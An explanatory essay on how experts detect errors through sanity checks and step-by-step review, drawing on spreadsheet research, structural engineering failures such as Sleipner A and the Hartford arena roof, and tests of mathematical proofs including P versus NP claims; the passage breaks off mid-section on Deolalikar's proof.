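# Sanity checks and overall judgement in how experts find errors

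## Two ways of checking finished work

Experts have two ways of looking for errors in finished work such as a design calculation, a mathematical proof, a set of accounts or a diagnosis. In a whole-result check, they compare the result with what they know independently, without following the steps that produced it. In a step-by-step check, they go through the steps in order and test whether each one follows from, or fits, the steps before it. People whose work depends on checking disagree about which to trust more.

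### A bid for a wall

A short calculation shows the difference. In *Hitting the Wall* (1996), the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko gave 72 business students a simple problem about a builder's bid for a wall. The wall is to be 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, and brick costs $2 a cubic foot. Two people will each work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour. Fringe benefits add 20% to wages, and the builder adds 30% to the total cost as profit. The calculation below, in dollars, contains two planted errors.

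1. Volume: 20 × 6 × 2 = 240 cubic feet
2. Brick: 240 × 200 = 48,000
3. Labour: 2 people × 3 days × 8 hours = 48 hours
4. Wages: 48 × 10 = 480
5. Benefits: 20% of 240 = 48
6. Cost: 48,000 + 480 + 48 = 48,528
7. Bid: 48,528 × 1.3 = 63,086

On line 2, the price of brick is missing its decimal point, so $2.00 became $200. On line 5, the estimator calculated benefits on one worker's pay and forgot the other's.

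A builder can reject this bid with a whole-result check, without reading any of the lines, because $63,086 is far too much for a wall that two people put up in three days. The builder then knows that something is wrong but not where, and still has to find the error in line 2. With the decimal point restored, the bid comes to $1,310, while the correct total is $1,373. The two figures are less than 5% apart and either is a believable price, so checking the total again doesn't reveal the remaining mistake, which is about benefits. This is a masked error, one that leaves the final result unchanged or changes it too little to notice, and somebody has to read line 5 to find it.

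A step-by-step check would have found both errors, though it would have meant reading seven lines instead of one number. The extra reading is trivial here but less so in ordinary office work. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) cites a census of two organisations whose servers held 65,806 spreadsheets, with an average of more than 4,000 formulas each.

### Sanity checks and overall impressions

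People often use the word "intuition" for two different things when they describe how the builder rejects the $63,086 bid. The builder may have a rule, such as sending any bid more than ten times the price of the last similar wall back to the estimator. This is a sanity check, a quick check of the whole result against a stated criterion. Other common criteria are a rough estimate, a total that has to match another total, and a special case whose answer is known. A colleague can apply the same rule, or object that ten is the wrong multiple.

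The builder may also sense at once that the number is wrong. An overall impression, or gestalt judgement, is an expert's immediate sense that something is right or wrong, formed before any reason comes to mind. Fernandez Cruz, Arango-Muñoz and Volz (2015) study a closely related feeling, the "feeling of error", which they treat as metacognitive, meaning that it is about one's own thinking.

A puzzle that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous shows the difference between a sanity check and an overall impression. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? About half of people immediately answer ten cents, and Panko notes that they feel as sure of it as they do of an easy subtraction. Putting the answer back into the puzzle is a sanity check, because the prices have to meet both conditions. Ten cents seems right but fails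 the check, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Fast thinking of this kind produces an answer and a feeling of confidence together, and the confidence doesn't indicate how well founded the answer is. An expert's impression may be far more reliable under the right conditions, but a second person still can't test it.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

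The catch rate of a check is the share of faulty results that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct results that it flags. The probability that a flagged result is faulty, or that a passed result is correct, depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all checked results that are faulty.

The wall experiment gives real counts for all of these. Of the 72 bids, 27 contained errors, a base rate of 38%. Panko then gave most of the students 20 minutes of instruction in finding spreadsheet errors and handed back their own spreadsheets without saying whether they contained any. In the table, a faulty bid counts as flagged if its author found and corrected the error, and a correct bid counts as flagged if its author changed it.

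| Bids | Rechecked by their authors | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 19 | 3 | Catch rate 16% |
| Correct | At most 45 | 0 | False alarm rate 0% |

A false alarm rate of zero doesn't show that a check finds errors, because a check that flags nothing has the same rate. If the people who prepared the 27 faulty bids had all rechecked them with the same success, they would have corrected about four. That would leave 23 wrong bids among the 68 that nobody flagged, so a third of the bids that passed would still be wrong, only slightly better than the 38% at the start.

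False alarms start to matter when errors are rare. Suppose a check catches 80% of faulty results and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 375 of 1,000 results are faulty, it flags 300 of them and about 31 correct ones, so about nine in ten flags are right. If only 10 are faulty, it flags 8 of them and about 50 correct ones, so about six in seven flags are false alarms. A person who works through those flags will soon stop taking them seriously, even though the check is the same in both cases.

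The base rate of error also rises with the number of steps. If each step has the same small chance *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, then the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The students got 1.7% of cells wrong, and the model solution had 25 cells, so the formula predicts that about 35% of bids would contain an error, close to the 38% that Panko counted. For 100 cells it predicts 82%. The paper also says that an error rate of 1% over ten or twenty cells makes the probability of an error very close to 100%, but the formula gives 10% and 18%. A reader can find this mistake by applying the formula to the example. Working spreadsheets fit the general pattern. In Panko's later tally of 85 that inspectors had examined intensively, usually for several days each, 94% contained errors.

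### How people notice errors

Much of what psychologists know about how people discover their own errors goes back to a 1984 study by C. M. Allwood, in which students thought aloud while solving statistics problems. The recordings allowed Allwood to trace errors from when students made them to when they noticed them, if they did. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) describes three kinds of episode in which students noticed errors. In what Allwood called a standard check, students reviewed their work as a precaution, without suspecting a mistake. In an error suspicion, a result or procedure puzzled them, and they looked for a mistake without being able to say what was wrong. Students could also identify a particular mistake right away, which Allwood called forming a direct error hypothesis.

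Suspicion and direct recognition both depend on noticing something odd. A bid of $63,086 would be odd enough to trigger them, and an estimator who has dropped decimal points before might look straight at the price of brick. A bid of $1,310 would trigger neither. Standard checks need no trigger, and according to Panko they often found problems that the other kinds of episode had missed.

How often students noticed an error depended heavily on its type. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) reports Allwood's figures for the 327 errors the students made.

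| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Noticed by the student | Share of errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as a miscalculation | About 60% | 83% | 29% |
| Solution method | About 25%, with higher-level mathematics | 48% | 40%, with higher-level mathematics |
| Higher-level mathematics | (counted above) | 25% | (counted above) |
| Skipped step | 9% | None | 29% |

By these proportions, roughly a third of the errors remained. Miscalculations were by far the most common error but made up less than a third of those left. Skipped steps were rare, but just as many of them remained because the students noticed none of them. A miscalculation often produces a strange number, but a wrong method applied correctly tends to produce an ordinary-looking one, and a skipped step leaves nothing on the page to reread.

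The wall bids show the same thing. Of their 30 errors, 17 were omissions, and in 11 of those the student overlooked that the crew had two people. That omission lowers the brick bid from $1,373 to $998, which still looks like a plausible price for a wall. A careless step-by-step check would also miss it, because every line the student wrote follows from the one before. To find it, the checker has to reread the problem and ask what the bid should include.

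An earlier experiment bears more directly on the choice between the two checks. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had ten people think aloud over two statistics problems and told ten to check the previous substep, in various ways, after each one. The participants noticed 25 of 56 errors, most often by seeing that a computation had produced an extreme value, which is a small whole-result check applied partway through. The instructions to check eliminated nine errors, but participants strongly tended to follow them by rote, so requiring a check at every step does not guarantee that anybody thinks about every step.

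Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, review the research that followed and explain the pattern by what a person compares the work with. They divide errors into slips, where the plan is sound but the execution goes wrong; lapses, where the person forgets an action; and mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong. A slip conflicts with what the person meant to do, so they can often notice it as it happens. Someone who makes a mistake does what they intended, so only an unexpected outcome or another person can reveal it. The distinction between noticing an error from the action and noticing it from the outcome comes from Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes. Checking the whole result can therefore catch mistakes that rereading tends to miss, because someone who still believes in a wrong plan can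 compare every step with it and find nothing wrong.

Forgotten actions are not always as hard to catch as Allwood's figures suggest. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed reports of aviation incidents and found that routine checks of the aircraft's settings and performance revealed most lapses. Slips and mistakes were found about equally often through routine checks and by watching the immediate outcome of an action. The contrast with Allwood's results probably arises because a routine check in aviation compares the aircraft with an external standard, such as a required setting or an assigned altitude, while a student rereading a solution has only the solution. Incident reports cannot show what proportion of errors are caught, though, because they include only errors that somebody noticed.

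Often that person was an air traffic controller, not the pilot, and there is other evidence that people are poor judges of their own work. The catch rate was 16% in the wall experiment, where students checked their own spreadsheets, and about half in two experiments by Galletta and colleagues, where participants checked spreadsheets that the experimenters had made and planted with errors. The comparison is loose, because any error left in a student's own spreadsheet is one the student has already missed once. Blavier and colleagues cite a study in which outside observers noticed mistakes more easily than slips, the reverse of the usual order, which makes sense if an observer does not share the faulty plan. A second person can go wrong in other ways. Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, argues that people who work through yes-or-no checklists drift towards answering yes, because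 nearly everything they check is right. Nakata recommends having them report a value they cannot guess, such as how many lux a lamp gives instead of whether it is on, but supports this advice with examples, not measurements.

### Where checkers disagree

People remember the errors they fix but, as Panko points out, have no idea how many remain, so they can learn little about their own catch rate from long experience of catching errors. Understandably, experienced checkers disagree about how to check. Some think experts find most errors by judging the whole, seeing that a result cannot be right and only then looking for the faulty step. Others trust only a check of every step, since wrong results can look ordinary. Still others want both checks, done independently so that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact: how many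 of the errors that matter show in the final result, when an expert's overall impression deserves trust, and how often a surprising result turns out to be true or an expected one wrong. The same questions now arise for answers that AI systems assemble from many steps, as does the question of how well AI models can do either kind of check themselves.

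## Why engineers check results with rough estimates

Structural engineers make the best practical case for judging the whole result first. Software does most of their arithmetic, which is far more than anyone could follow, and rarely gets it wrong. Schwinger and Heller (2010), in *Validating the Results of Structural Engineering Software*, attribute most errors in computer-generated designs to people who enter wrong data, overlook a default setting or misunderstand how a program works. Every later step can then follow correctly from a wrong input. They advise a reviewer to ask first whether the design as a whole makes sense, then compare it with a few hand calculations.

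Reviewers also have little time. For *State of Internal Design Review Process in Structural Engineering*, Crocker and Eatherton (2023) interviewed 22 people at 16 American firms about how they review designs before sending them out. Firms that design buildings spent between 3% and 10% as many hours on review as on design, and 5% was typical. At that rate, a design that took 1,000 hours gets 50 hours of review, which isn't enough to redo it. The few bridge engineers in the study reported more, between 15% and 40%.

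The engineers' best argument for rough estimates is that the errors that matter most are large. Hanson (2006), in *Quick Methods*, sorts errors into simplifications of the real structure, assumptions in the design equations, rounding, and human error. Design codes require engineers to assume heavier loads and weaker materials than they expect, and this margin absorbs most errors of the first three kinds. It isn't meant to cover human errors, such as typing 1 instead of 10. Small human errors may still fit within the margin, so a reviewer with 50 hours should look for large ones first, and a rough estimate can find many of those in minutes.

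### The tools and the faults they expose

The most dependable tool is a total that has to balance. A building at rest presses down on its supports exactly as hard as they push up, so the support reactions, the upward forces that the software calculates at the foundations, must add up to the weight of the building and everything in it. Take an office block with eight floors of 1,200 square metres, and suppose that structure, furniture and people together weigh about 10 kilonewtons (kN) per square metre, or roughly a tonne. The building then weighs about

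8 × 1,200 × 10 = 96,000 kN.

If the computed reactions total 9,600 kN, the engineer can be sure they are wrong without knowing the weight of the furniture. The total is exactly one tenth of the estimate, which suggests checking whether somebody entered a floor load of 1 instead of 10.

Hanson recommends the same comparison for wind and other sideways loads, which must equal the total horizontal force at the base. A mismatch can reveal loads that somebody left out or entered twice. Schwinger and Heller say a common cause is that an engineer doesn't realise the program adds the structure's own weight by default, or wrongly assumes that it does. Jones, in *Error Checking and the Black Box*, warns that the totals can differ even when the loads are correct, because programs often multiply loads by safety factors. An engineer may have to run the model again without those factors before the totals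 can match. Even then, a match doesn't show that each column carries its proper share.

Checking units catches formulas with a missing or extra quantity. The bending moment at the middle of a simple beam, a measure of how strongly the load bends it, is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span. Its units are kN/m × m² = kN·m. Someone who forgets to square the span gets an answer in kN, which is a unit of force, not moment. The check would miss a 6 written in place of the 8, because the units would still be correct.

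Units can also be of the right kind but the wrong size, as in the mix-up between metric and US units that caused the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. A repository copy of *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) contains a harmless example. It gives the estimated weight of a steel roof frame as 0.862 pascals. A pascal is one newton per square metre, so the frame would weigh about as much as a single layer of office paper over the same area. The same sentence also gives the weight as 18 pounds per square foot, which is 862 pascals, so the metric figure should be in kilopascals.

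A limiting case is an extreme version of a problem whose answer is already known. If the ends of a single beam can turn freely, the moment there is zero, and if they can't turn at all, it is *wL*²/12. Real connections fall somewhere between, so the moment at the ends of a 6-metre beam that carries 20 kN per metre should be between 0 and 60 kN·m. A figure outside that range points to a mistake in the load or the supports. Hanson also suggests that when nobody knows how stiff a connection will be, engineers can analyse both extremes and design for the worse one.

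Rules of thumb condense the experience of many earlier projects. Hanson lists rules that a steel beam should be about one twenty-fourth as deep as it is long, and a reinforced concrete beam about one eighteenth. A beam spanning 30 feet should therefore be about 15 inches deep in steel or 20 inches in concrete. Thomas (2009), in *If You Want it Done Right, Do it Yourself*, mentions a standard steel beam about 8 inches deep as a bad guess for a 30-foot girder, and that is only about half the depth the rule suggests. If a program proposes that beam, somebody has probably entered the wrong load or span. Unusual buildings can depart from such rules for good reasons, though, so a surprising depth is weaker evidence of error than support reactions that don't add up to the total load.

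Checking the deflected shape mostly exposes faults in how the parts of a model connect, which can be present even when the weight balances perfectly. Analysis software can draw the loaded structure with its movements exaggerated, and an engineer can compare the drawing with how the structure should bend. A beam that runs continuously over a middle support should form a smooth hump there. Jones explains that a sharp peak means the model is wrong, since a continuous beam can't fold as if it had a hinge. Hanson looks at the feet of columns that resist wind. If the columns lean from the very bottom, the model allows them to turn at the base, and the engineer has to decide whether that was intended.

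### How accurate an estimate can be

An estimate can only expose errors larger than its own uncertainty. Suppose an engineer multiplies five quantities and knows each only to within a factor of 2, so that the true value probably lies between half and twice the guess. If all five guesses were too low by a factor of 2, the product would be too low by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. With independent guesses this is unlikely, because some will be too high and others too low. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the uncertainties of independent quantities combine by adding their squares:

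log₁₀ *F* = √(5 × (log₁₀ 2)²) ≈ 0.673, so *F* ≈ 4.7.

The product is therefore good to within a factor of about 4.7, with the same confidence that the engineer has in each guess. If the errors in the logarithms follow a bell curve and each guess is within a factor of 2 about two times in three, a correct result will still differ from the estimate by more than a factor of ten about one time in seven. If each guess is instead within a factor of 2 nineteen times in twenty, this happens only about once in 280. These figures also assume that the errors are independent. Five guesses from the same outdated project may all be too low, and the error can then approach a factor of 32.

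Estimates for buildings are usually much better than this, because engineers know most of the factors. In the office block, the number of floors and their area come from the drawings, and only the load per square metre is uncertain. If that is right to within 20%, the building weighs between about 77,000 and 115,000 kN. Schwinger and Heller suggest that an engineer can reasonably trust the computer's result if a quick hand calculation comes within about 10% of it, and should suspect an error if the two differ by more than 20%. These are working rules from practice, and the two engineers give no data on how often the rules fail.

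The rules can miss serious mistakes. If somebody leaves a floor of the office block out of the model, the reactions total 84,000 kN, 12.5% below the estimate. A reviewer might easily blame the difference on the rough load figure. Counting the floors in the model would reveal the error.

### What engineers remember finding

Hanson interviewed 35 structural engineers from nine firms and asked about times they had found something unreasonable in the results of an analysis or design. They described 67 specific instances and 20 common problems. Hanson sorted these 87 cases by how the engineers had found the error.

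| How engineers found the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Comparison, such as a hand calculation against computer results | 23 |
| Previous experience | 22 |
| In the field, during or after construction | 14 |
| Other, including procedural checks | 14 |
| Rules of thumb | 7 |
| Visualisation | 5 |
| Not reported | 2 |

Comparison, experience and rules of thumb account for 52 of the cases, so the engineers evidently find many errors by judging results. Visualisation is harder to classify because it usually means imagining a section through the building and following the forces down to the foundations, which is closer to a step-by-step check. The errors in the 14 field cases got past every check in the office.

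These recollections, like the aviation incident reports, don't provide a catch rate, and engineers asked about unreasonable results will mainly recall errors that made a result look unreasonable. Measuring a catch rate requires designs with known errors, as in Stewart and Melchers' surveys of engineers. *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (Hanson, 2021) classifies 145 pieces of information from interviews with 35 engineers, apparently the same ones. The new categories include "Extreme Value" and "Information Check", and Hanson concludes that training in quality control should draw heavily on comparison.

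Hanson has also tested whether people can learn to judge results. *Blinded by the Byte* reports that practising engineers picked the most reasonable of several answers almost twice as often as students from a traditional course. Students who learned the engineers' methods substantially narrowed the gap, and those in an advanced elective became better than the practitioners at justifying their choice. An earlier comparison, *Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Structural Analysis Results* (Hanson, 2006), found that students with and without the training had similar views on the importance of checking, so the training seems to have improved their skill more than their attitude. However, a multiple-choice test makes judging results easier, because the right answer is among the options and students know that the others are wrong.

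In practice, reviewers comment on more than numbers that look wrong. In Crocker and Eatherton's 20 interviews, the most common topic was the load path, the route by which forces reach the ground, which came up in five. Poor communication on drawings and problems with software each came up in four, and three mentioned whether a builder could build the design. An estimate of the total weight would reveal few of these faults.

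Engineers rely more on the overall result when another firm has done the detailed design and taken legal responsibility for it. Engineers mentioned checking such work against the intent of the original design in 12 of the 20 interviews, but mentioned reviewing how the other firm had arrived at it in only two. They use the term "overview checking" for a review that doesn't redo or follow the calculations.

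### The Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform called Sleipner A sank in a fjord near Stavanger while its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering it into the water to prepare for fitting the deck. Nobody died, but the loss came to about $700 million (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000, *Failure of an Offshore Platform*). The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells with small triangular spaces, or tricells, between them. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater as the base went down, so their walls had to withstand great pressure from inside. One wall failed under the pressure of about 65 metres of water.

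Engineers had calculated the forces with finite element analysis, in which software divides a structure into many small blocks. The owner, Statoil, investigated and found that the model had underestimated the shear, the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. In the area that failed, the computed shear was 53% of the correct value, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), although other accounts give a slightly smaller shortfall. The engineers had also arranged the steel reinforcement badly and hadn't separately analysed the joint between the walls.

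The correct shear can be worked out in one line. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise for engineers who use simulation software, treats the wall as a beam under even pressure. By symmetry, each end carries half the load, so the shear at the end is half the pressure times the span. In the exercise, the wall spans 5 metres and the pressure under 65 metres of water is about 650 kN per square metre, so the shear is about 1,600 kN per metre of the wall's height. A model that produced 53% of this would show about 860 kN, which is 47% too low and far outside Schwinger and Heller's 20% margin.

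The model went wrong because its blocks were too large and too skewed. Shear in the wall is zero in the middle and rises steadily towards the ends, so a single block covering half the span gives an average of about half the peak. An engineer can correct for this if the blocks are undistorted, but skewed blocks make the average itself wrong. When NAFEMS tried blocks shaped like those in the Sleipner model, the result fell 62% short of the true shear at the end of the wall. Adding up the support reactions would not have revealed the error, because in models of this kind the forces at the corners of the blocks balance the applied load however coarse the blocks are. The error enters when the software converts those forces into stresses.

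The calculation is simple, but it is less clear whether anyone had reason to do it. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) quotes a professor of marine engineering who thought any second-year student with a slide rule would have noticed the error. Wackers, who interviewed several of the platform's engineers, thinks the error became easy to see only once investigators knew where to look. One of the company's senior engineers recognised the danger in the shape of the tricells when the accident committee laid out the details, after the platform had sunk in the fjord.

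This objection has a lot of merit. The software covered several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads, and engineers could check by hand only the places it marked as critical, so they were using its output to decide which parts of that output to check. Collins and colleagues explain that the ends of the tricell walls were not marked because the computed shear was too low and the estimated strength too high.

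Wackers describes another reason they had to look there. In the 1970s, Norwegian Contractors had found cracks in the corners of the tricells on an earlier platform, Statfjord A, and had changed later designs to prevent them. Sleipner A's tricells were also open to the sea, while those in the preceding series of platforms had closed tops, so the builders could control the water pressure inside. Sleipner A was the first platform of this type for which the company did the main analysis itself. The wrong number is easier to notice in hindsight, but an engineer in 1988 listing places to check by hand could reasonably have put this wall near the top.

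The platform might have failed even if the engineers had used the correct shear force. The wall had to hold back 70 metres of water, or 105 metres with the required safety factor of 1.5. The formula in the Norwegian building code overestimated the wall's strength and predicted failure at 120 metres, so an engineer with the correct shear could apparently still have passed the wall. Statoil's investigators likewise concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design. But the hand calculation would have shown a thin margin instead of the software's comfortable one, which might have prompted a closer look. Extending the stirrups, the steel bars that resist shear, further up the wall would have added about 20 metres to the depth it could withstand, enough for the platform to survive the operation but not to meet the full safety factor.

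Statoil's team criticised the project for having few independent evaluations of the results and too little control of the separate steps. The engineers went back to the hand methods of twenty years earlier to design the replacement. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and most of the structure was standing.

### The Hartford arena roof

People saw that something was wrong with the roof of the Hartford Civic Center Coliseum in Connecticut years before it collapsed. The roof was a steel space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of bars, measuring 300 by 360 feet. It fell in under heavy snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after five thousand basketball fans had gone home. The designers had relied on a computer analysis, which predicted that the middle of the roof would sag by 13 inches. Martin and Delatte report that after workers raised the frame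 into position, but before they added the roof deck, it sagged twice as much as predicted. The designers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected.

Other signs followed. A subcontractor had to alter the supports for the edge panels because the frame had bent too far for the panels to fit. The year after the roof was finished, a member of the public complained about the sag, and the engineers and the contractor assured the city that there was no problem.

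This was a check of the whole result, and it gave warning of a faulty roof before anyone knew what would happen. The doubled sag was reason for concern even without hindsight. The designers' answer would have been fair if sound roofs often sagged twice as far as predicted, but the sag of such a frame should grow roughly in proportion to the load, so a doubling takes about twice the load or half the stiffness. The frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the 18 the designers had assumed, which is only 28% more. Most of the extra sag needed another explanation, and the designers didn't look for one. They also had no agreed limit beyond which they had to look. A rule like Schwinger and Heller's would have required them to recheck the model at a difference of 100%.

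It is less certain that a hand calculation would have exposed the fault at the design stage. The engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated for the city, found that the outer bars in the top layer had braces only every 30 feet, although the design called for them every 15. The load at which a slender bar buckles is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between braces, so doubling the distance cuts that load to a quarter. An engineer can work this out in a moment, but one who took the 15-foot figure from the computer model would have repeated the mistake and found nothing wrong.

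Thomas argues that a thorough hand check should have revealed the errors, because it forces an engineer to consider the assumptions at each stage of the design. Thomas may be right, but this is a step-by-step check, not a rough estimate.

Engineers couldn't tell from the sag which part was at fault, and investigators still disagreed after the collapse. Lev Zetlin Associates blamed inadequate bracing. Loomis, Loomis and colleagues calculated that the bars had probably failed by twisting, which also fitted the sag during construction. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard. Finding the weakness in 1973 would have required a detailed examination of the frame, preferably by somebody who hadn't designed it. Hartford required an independent review of large private projects, but Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* explains that the arena didn't get one because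 the city owned it.

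## Why mathematicians distrust proofs that seem too good to be true

Mathematicians can check a proof as a whole by asking what else the same argument would prove. If it would also prove something false, it contains an error, even if nobody has found the faulty step. A proof doesn't end in a number, so it can't be checked against a rough estimate the way an engineer's result can. But the engineer's check is less conclusive, because a correct result can still differ from a rough estimate.

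### An argument that proves too much

A theorem from first-year calculus states that a continuous function on a closed interval, one that includes both endpoints, has a maximum. Here is an attempt to prove it for a function *f* whose values have an upper bound.

1. Let *M* be the smallest number that no value of *f* exceeds.
2. Choose points *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on in the interval, so that the values of *f* at these points get closer and closer to *M*.
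3. The interval has a finite length, so the points can't keep spreading out. Some endless selection of them closes in on a single point *c*.
4. Because *f* is continuous, its values at the selected points close in on *f*(*c*).
5. Those values also close in on *M*, so *f*(*c*) = *M*, and *f* has its maximum at *c*.

Every line looks reasonable, but none of them uses the endpoints. If the argument works, it must also work for *f*(*x*) = *x* on the open interval (0,1), which contains only the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. That function has no maximum there, because for any number below 1, there is a larger one that is also below 1. A reader can therefore tell that the argument is wrong before finding the mistake.

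In a proof this short, the counterexample also shows where the mistake is. *M* is 1, and the chosen points could be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. They converge to *c* = 1, which lies outside the interval, so the *f*(*c*) in line 4 doesn't exist. A closed interval contains every point that a sequence of its members can converge to, and stating this in line 3 repairs the proof. The test showed only that this argument didn't prove the theorem, which is still true.

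An author can answer the objection by pointing to a step that works in the intended case but fails in the other. In the repaired proof, that step is the remark about closed intervals.

### Hard problems with easy relatives

Researchers have had a lot of practice applying this test to claims to have settled the P versus NP question, for decades the most famous open problem in computer science. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the set of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers have long expected that some problems in NP are not in P, but this is very hard to prove.

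The usual example of a hard problem in NP is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions all hold. A fast method for 3SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, so a proof that P differs from NP has to rule one out. Two other problems look almost the same as 3SAT but can be solved quickly.

| Problem | Typical condition | Fast method |
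|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | *x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true | None if P differs from NP |
| 2SAT | *x* is true, or *y* is false | Set one variable and follow the choices it forces |
| XOR-SAT | An odd number of *x*, *y* and *z* are true | Solve the conditions as simultaneous equations |

One simple argument that 3SAT is hard fails because it would also prove that 2SAT takes exponential time, which is false. The argument is that *n* variables have 2ⁿ possible settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables, and ruling out each one takes at least a little time, so any method needs exponential time. This reasoning doesn't depend on the number of alternatives in each condition, so it applies equally to 2SAT. But the fast method for 2SAT rules out huge numbers of settings at once, and the argument doesn't rule out a shortcut for 3SAT too.

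A reader who reviews papers claiming mathematical breakthroughs described a typical failure in a comment on *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), a blog post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. One author had replied that the argument didn't apply to 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. That reply only restates the problem. The author needed to show which step of the proof would fail for 2SAT and why that step holds for 3SAT.

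### Aaronson's ten signs

Aaronson wanted to know how to decide, in ten minutes or less, whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He raised the question after Friedland claimed in a paper to have a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Aaronson found the claim implausible and asked to hear from anyone who had read the paper. Three people replied that it looked good, but a bug then came to light and Friedland, whom Aaronson calls a serious mathematician, retracted the claim.

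Two of the ten signs apply the test directly. One is that the approach seems to yield something much stronger than the authors claim, and perhaps something false. For example, a critic argued that the approach in Friedland's paper, if sound, would imply P = NP. This didn't refute the paper, as a false consequence would have, because nobody had proved that P and NP differ. But it was a good reason to look for a mistake, because a method for one fairly special problem had apparently solved thousands of others that its author never mentioned.

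The other sign is a conflict with a known impossibility result. Aaronson spent four months proving a limit on how quickly quantum computers can solve the collision problem, which asks for two inputs that give the same output under a function. Once or twice, he could then reject a paper without reading it because it claimed to beat that limit.

Two more signs concern the mathematics but take more judgement to apply. A paper may go straight into technicalities without a new idea, or its techniques may seem too weak for the problem. Aaronson considers weak techniques the hardest sign to apply, but often the decisive one. People can disagree about it. In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and their proof was correct. One commenter thought their paper showed several of the signs, including weak techniques. Aaronson replied that the paper had a big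 new idea and a believable reason why nobody had tried it before.

The remaining signs mostly concern presentation. The authors may not use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics, or may fill pages with textbook definitions or philosophical implications. Aaronson says, not entirely seriously, that the typesetting test catches at least 60% of mistaken breakthrough claims. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (experimentalmath.info, 2011) adds further signs, such as a thin list of references, and estimates that a big claim from an unlikely source has at most a 5% chance of being right.

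Passing the typesetting test is only weak evidence that a claim is right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are right, and that the test flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It would flag 570 wrong claims and only five right ones, which is useful to a reader who is short of time. But 380 of the 425 claims that pass, nearly nine in ten, would still be wrong.

Authors can also learn to avoid the surface signs of a bad proof. In April 2025, a commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) advertised a proof that P differs from NP, describing it as 12 papers and more than 100,000 words with a computer-checked core. Terence Tao observes in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* that flawed proofs from AI models also often look perfect on the surface. But good presentation doesn't help an author explain why an argument fails for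 2SAT.

### Barriers as ready-made tests

Complexity theorists have proved several theorems, known as barriers, showing that certain kinds of argument cannot settle P versus NP. A blogger at Computational Complexity (2021) tells students that progress on the problem has consisted of ruling out techniques. These theorems save reviewers a lot of work, because each one shows that a whole family of arguments would have a false or unlikely consequence.

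The oldest barrier is relativization. An oracle is an imaginary black box that instantly answers one fixed kind of question for any computer that consults it. In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. Many standard arguments about computers still work when every computer has the same oracle. If a proof that P differs from NP used only such arguments, it would also prove that they differ with the first oracle, which is false. A reviewer can therefore ask where the proof uses something that stops being true when an oracle is added. The argument about 2ⁿ settings also fails this test.

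Razborov and Rudich described another barrier, natural proofs, in the 1990s. It concerns circuits, networks of simple gates that combine true-or-false values. To prove that a function needs a large circuit, researchers often look for a property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. If a computer can also recognise the property efficiently, it can tell random functions from the imitations that cryptography relies on. A proof of this kind would break codes that most experts believe are secure. This is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction with a theorem, since the experts could be wrong about the codes, but an author should at least have noticed the consequence.

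Reviewers can also check whether a method proves the true results that it should. If P differs from NP, then several weaker kinds of machine can't solve SAT, the general form of 3SAT, and researchers have already proved this for some of them. Aaronson, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), wants to see more or less explicitly how a new proof covers those cases. This test is weaker, however, because mathematicians have sometimes solved a whole conjecture without any partial progress first, as Lipton notes in *P vs NP Proof Claims* (2021).

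### Deolalikar's proof

On 6 August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs sent other researchers a 103-page paper that claimed to prove that P differs from NP, according to MIT News' *3 questions*. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* explains that experts took it more seriously than most such claims because Deolalikar was a published scientist and the paper drew on promising research. Aaronson doubted the proof and promised Deolalikar $200,000 if it was right.

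Deolalikar's argument was about random SAT problems. When these have enough conditions, their solutions fall into a vast number of separate clusters, and Deolalikar argued that no polynomial-time method could deal with such a complicated arrangement.

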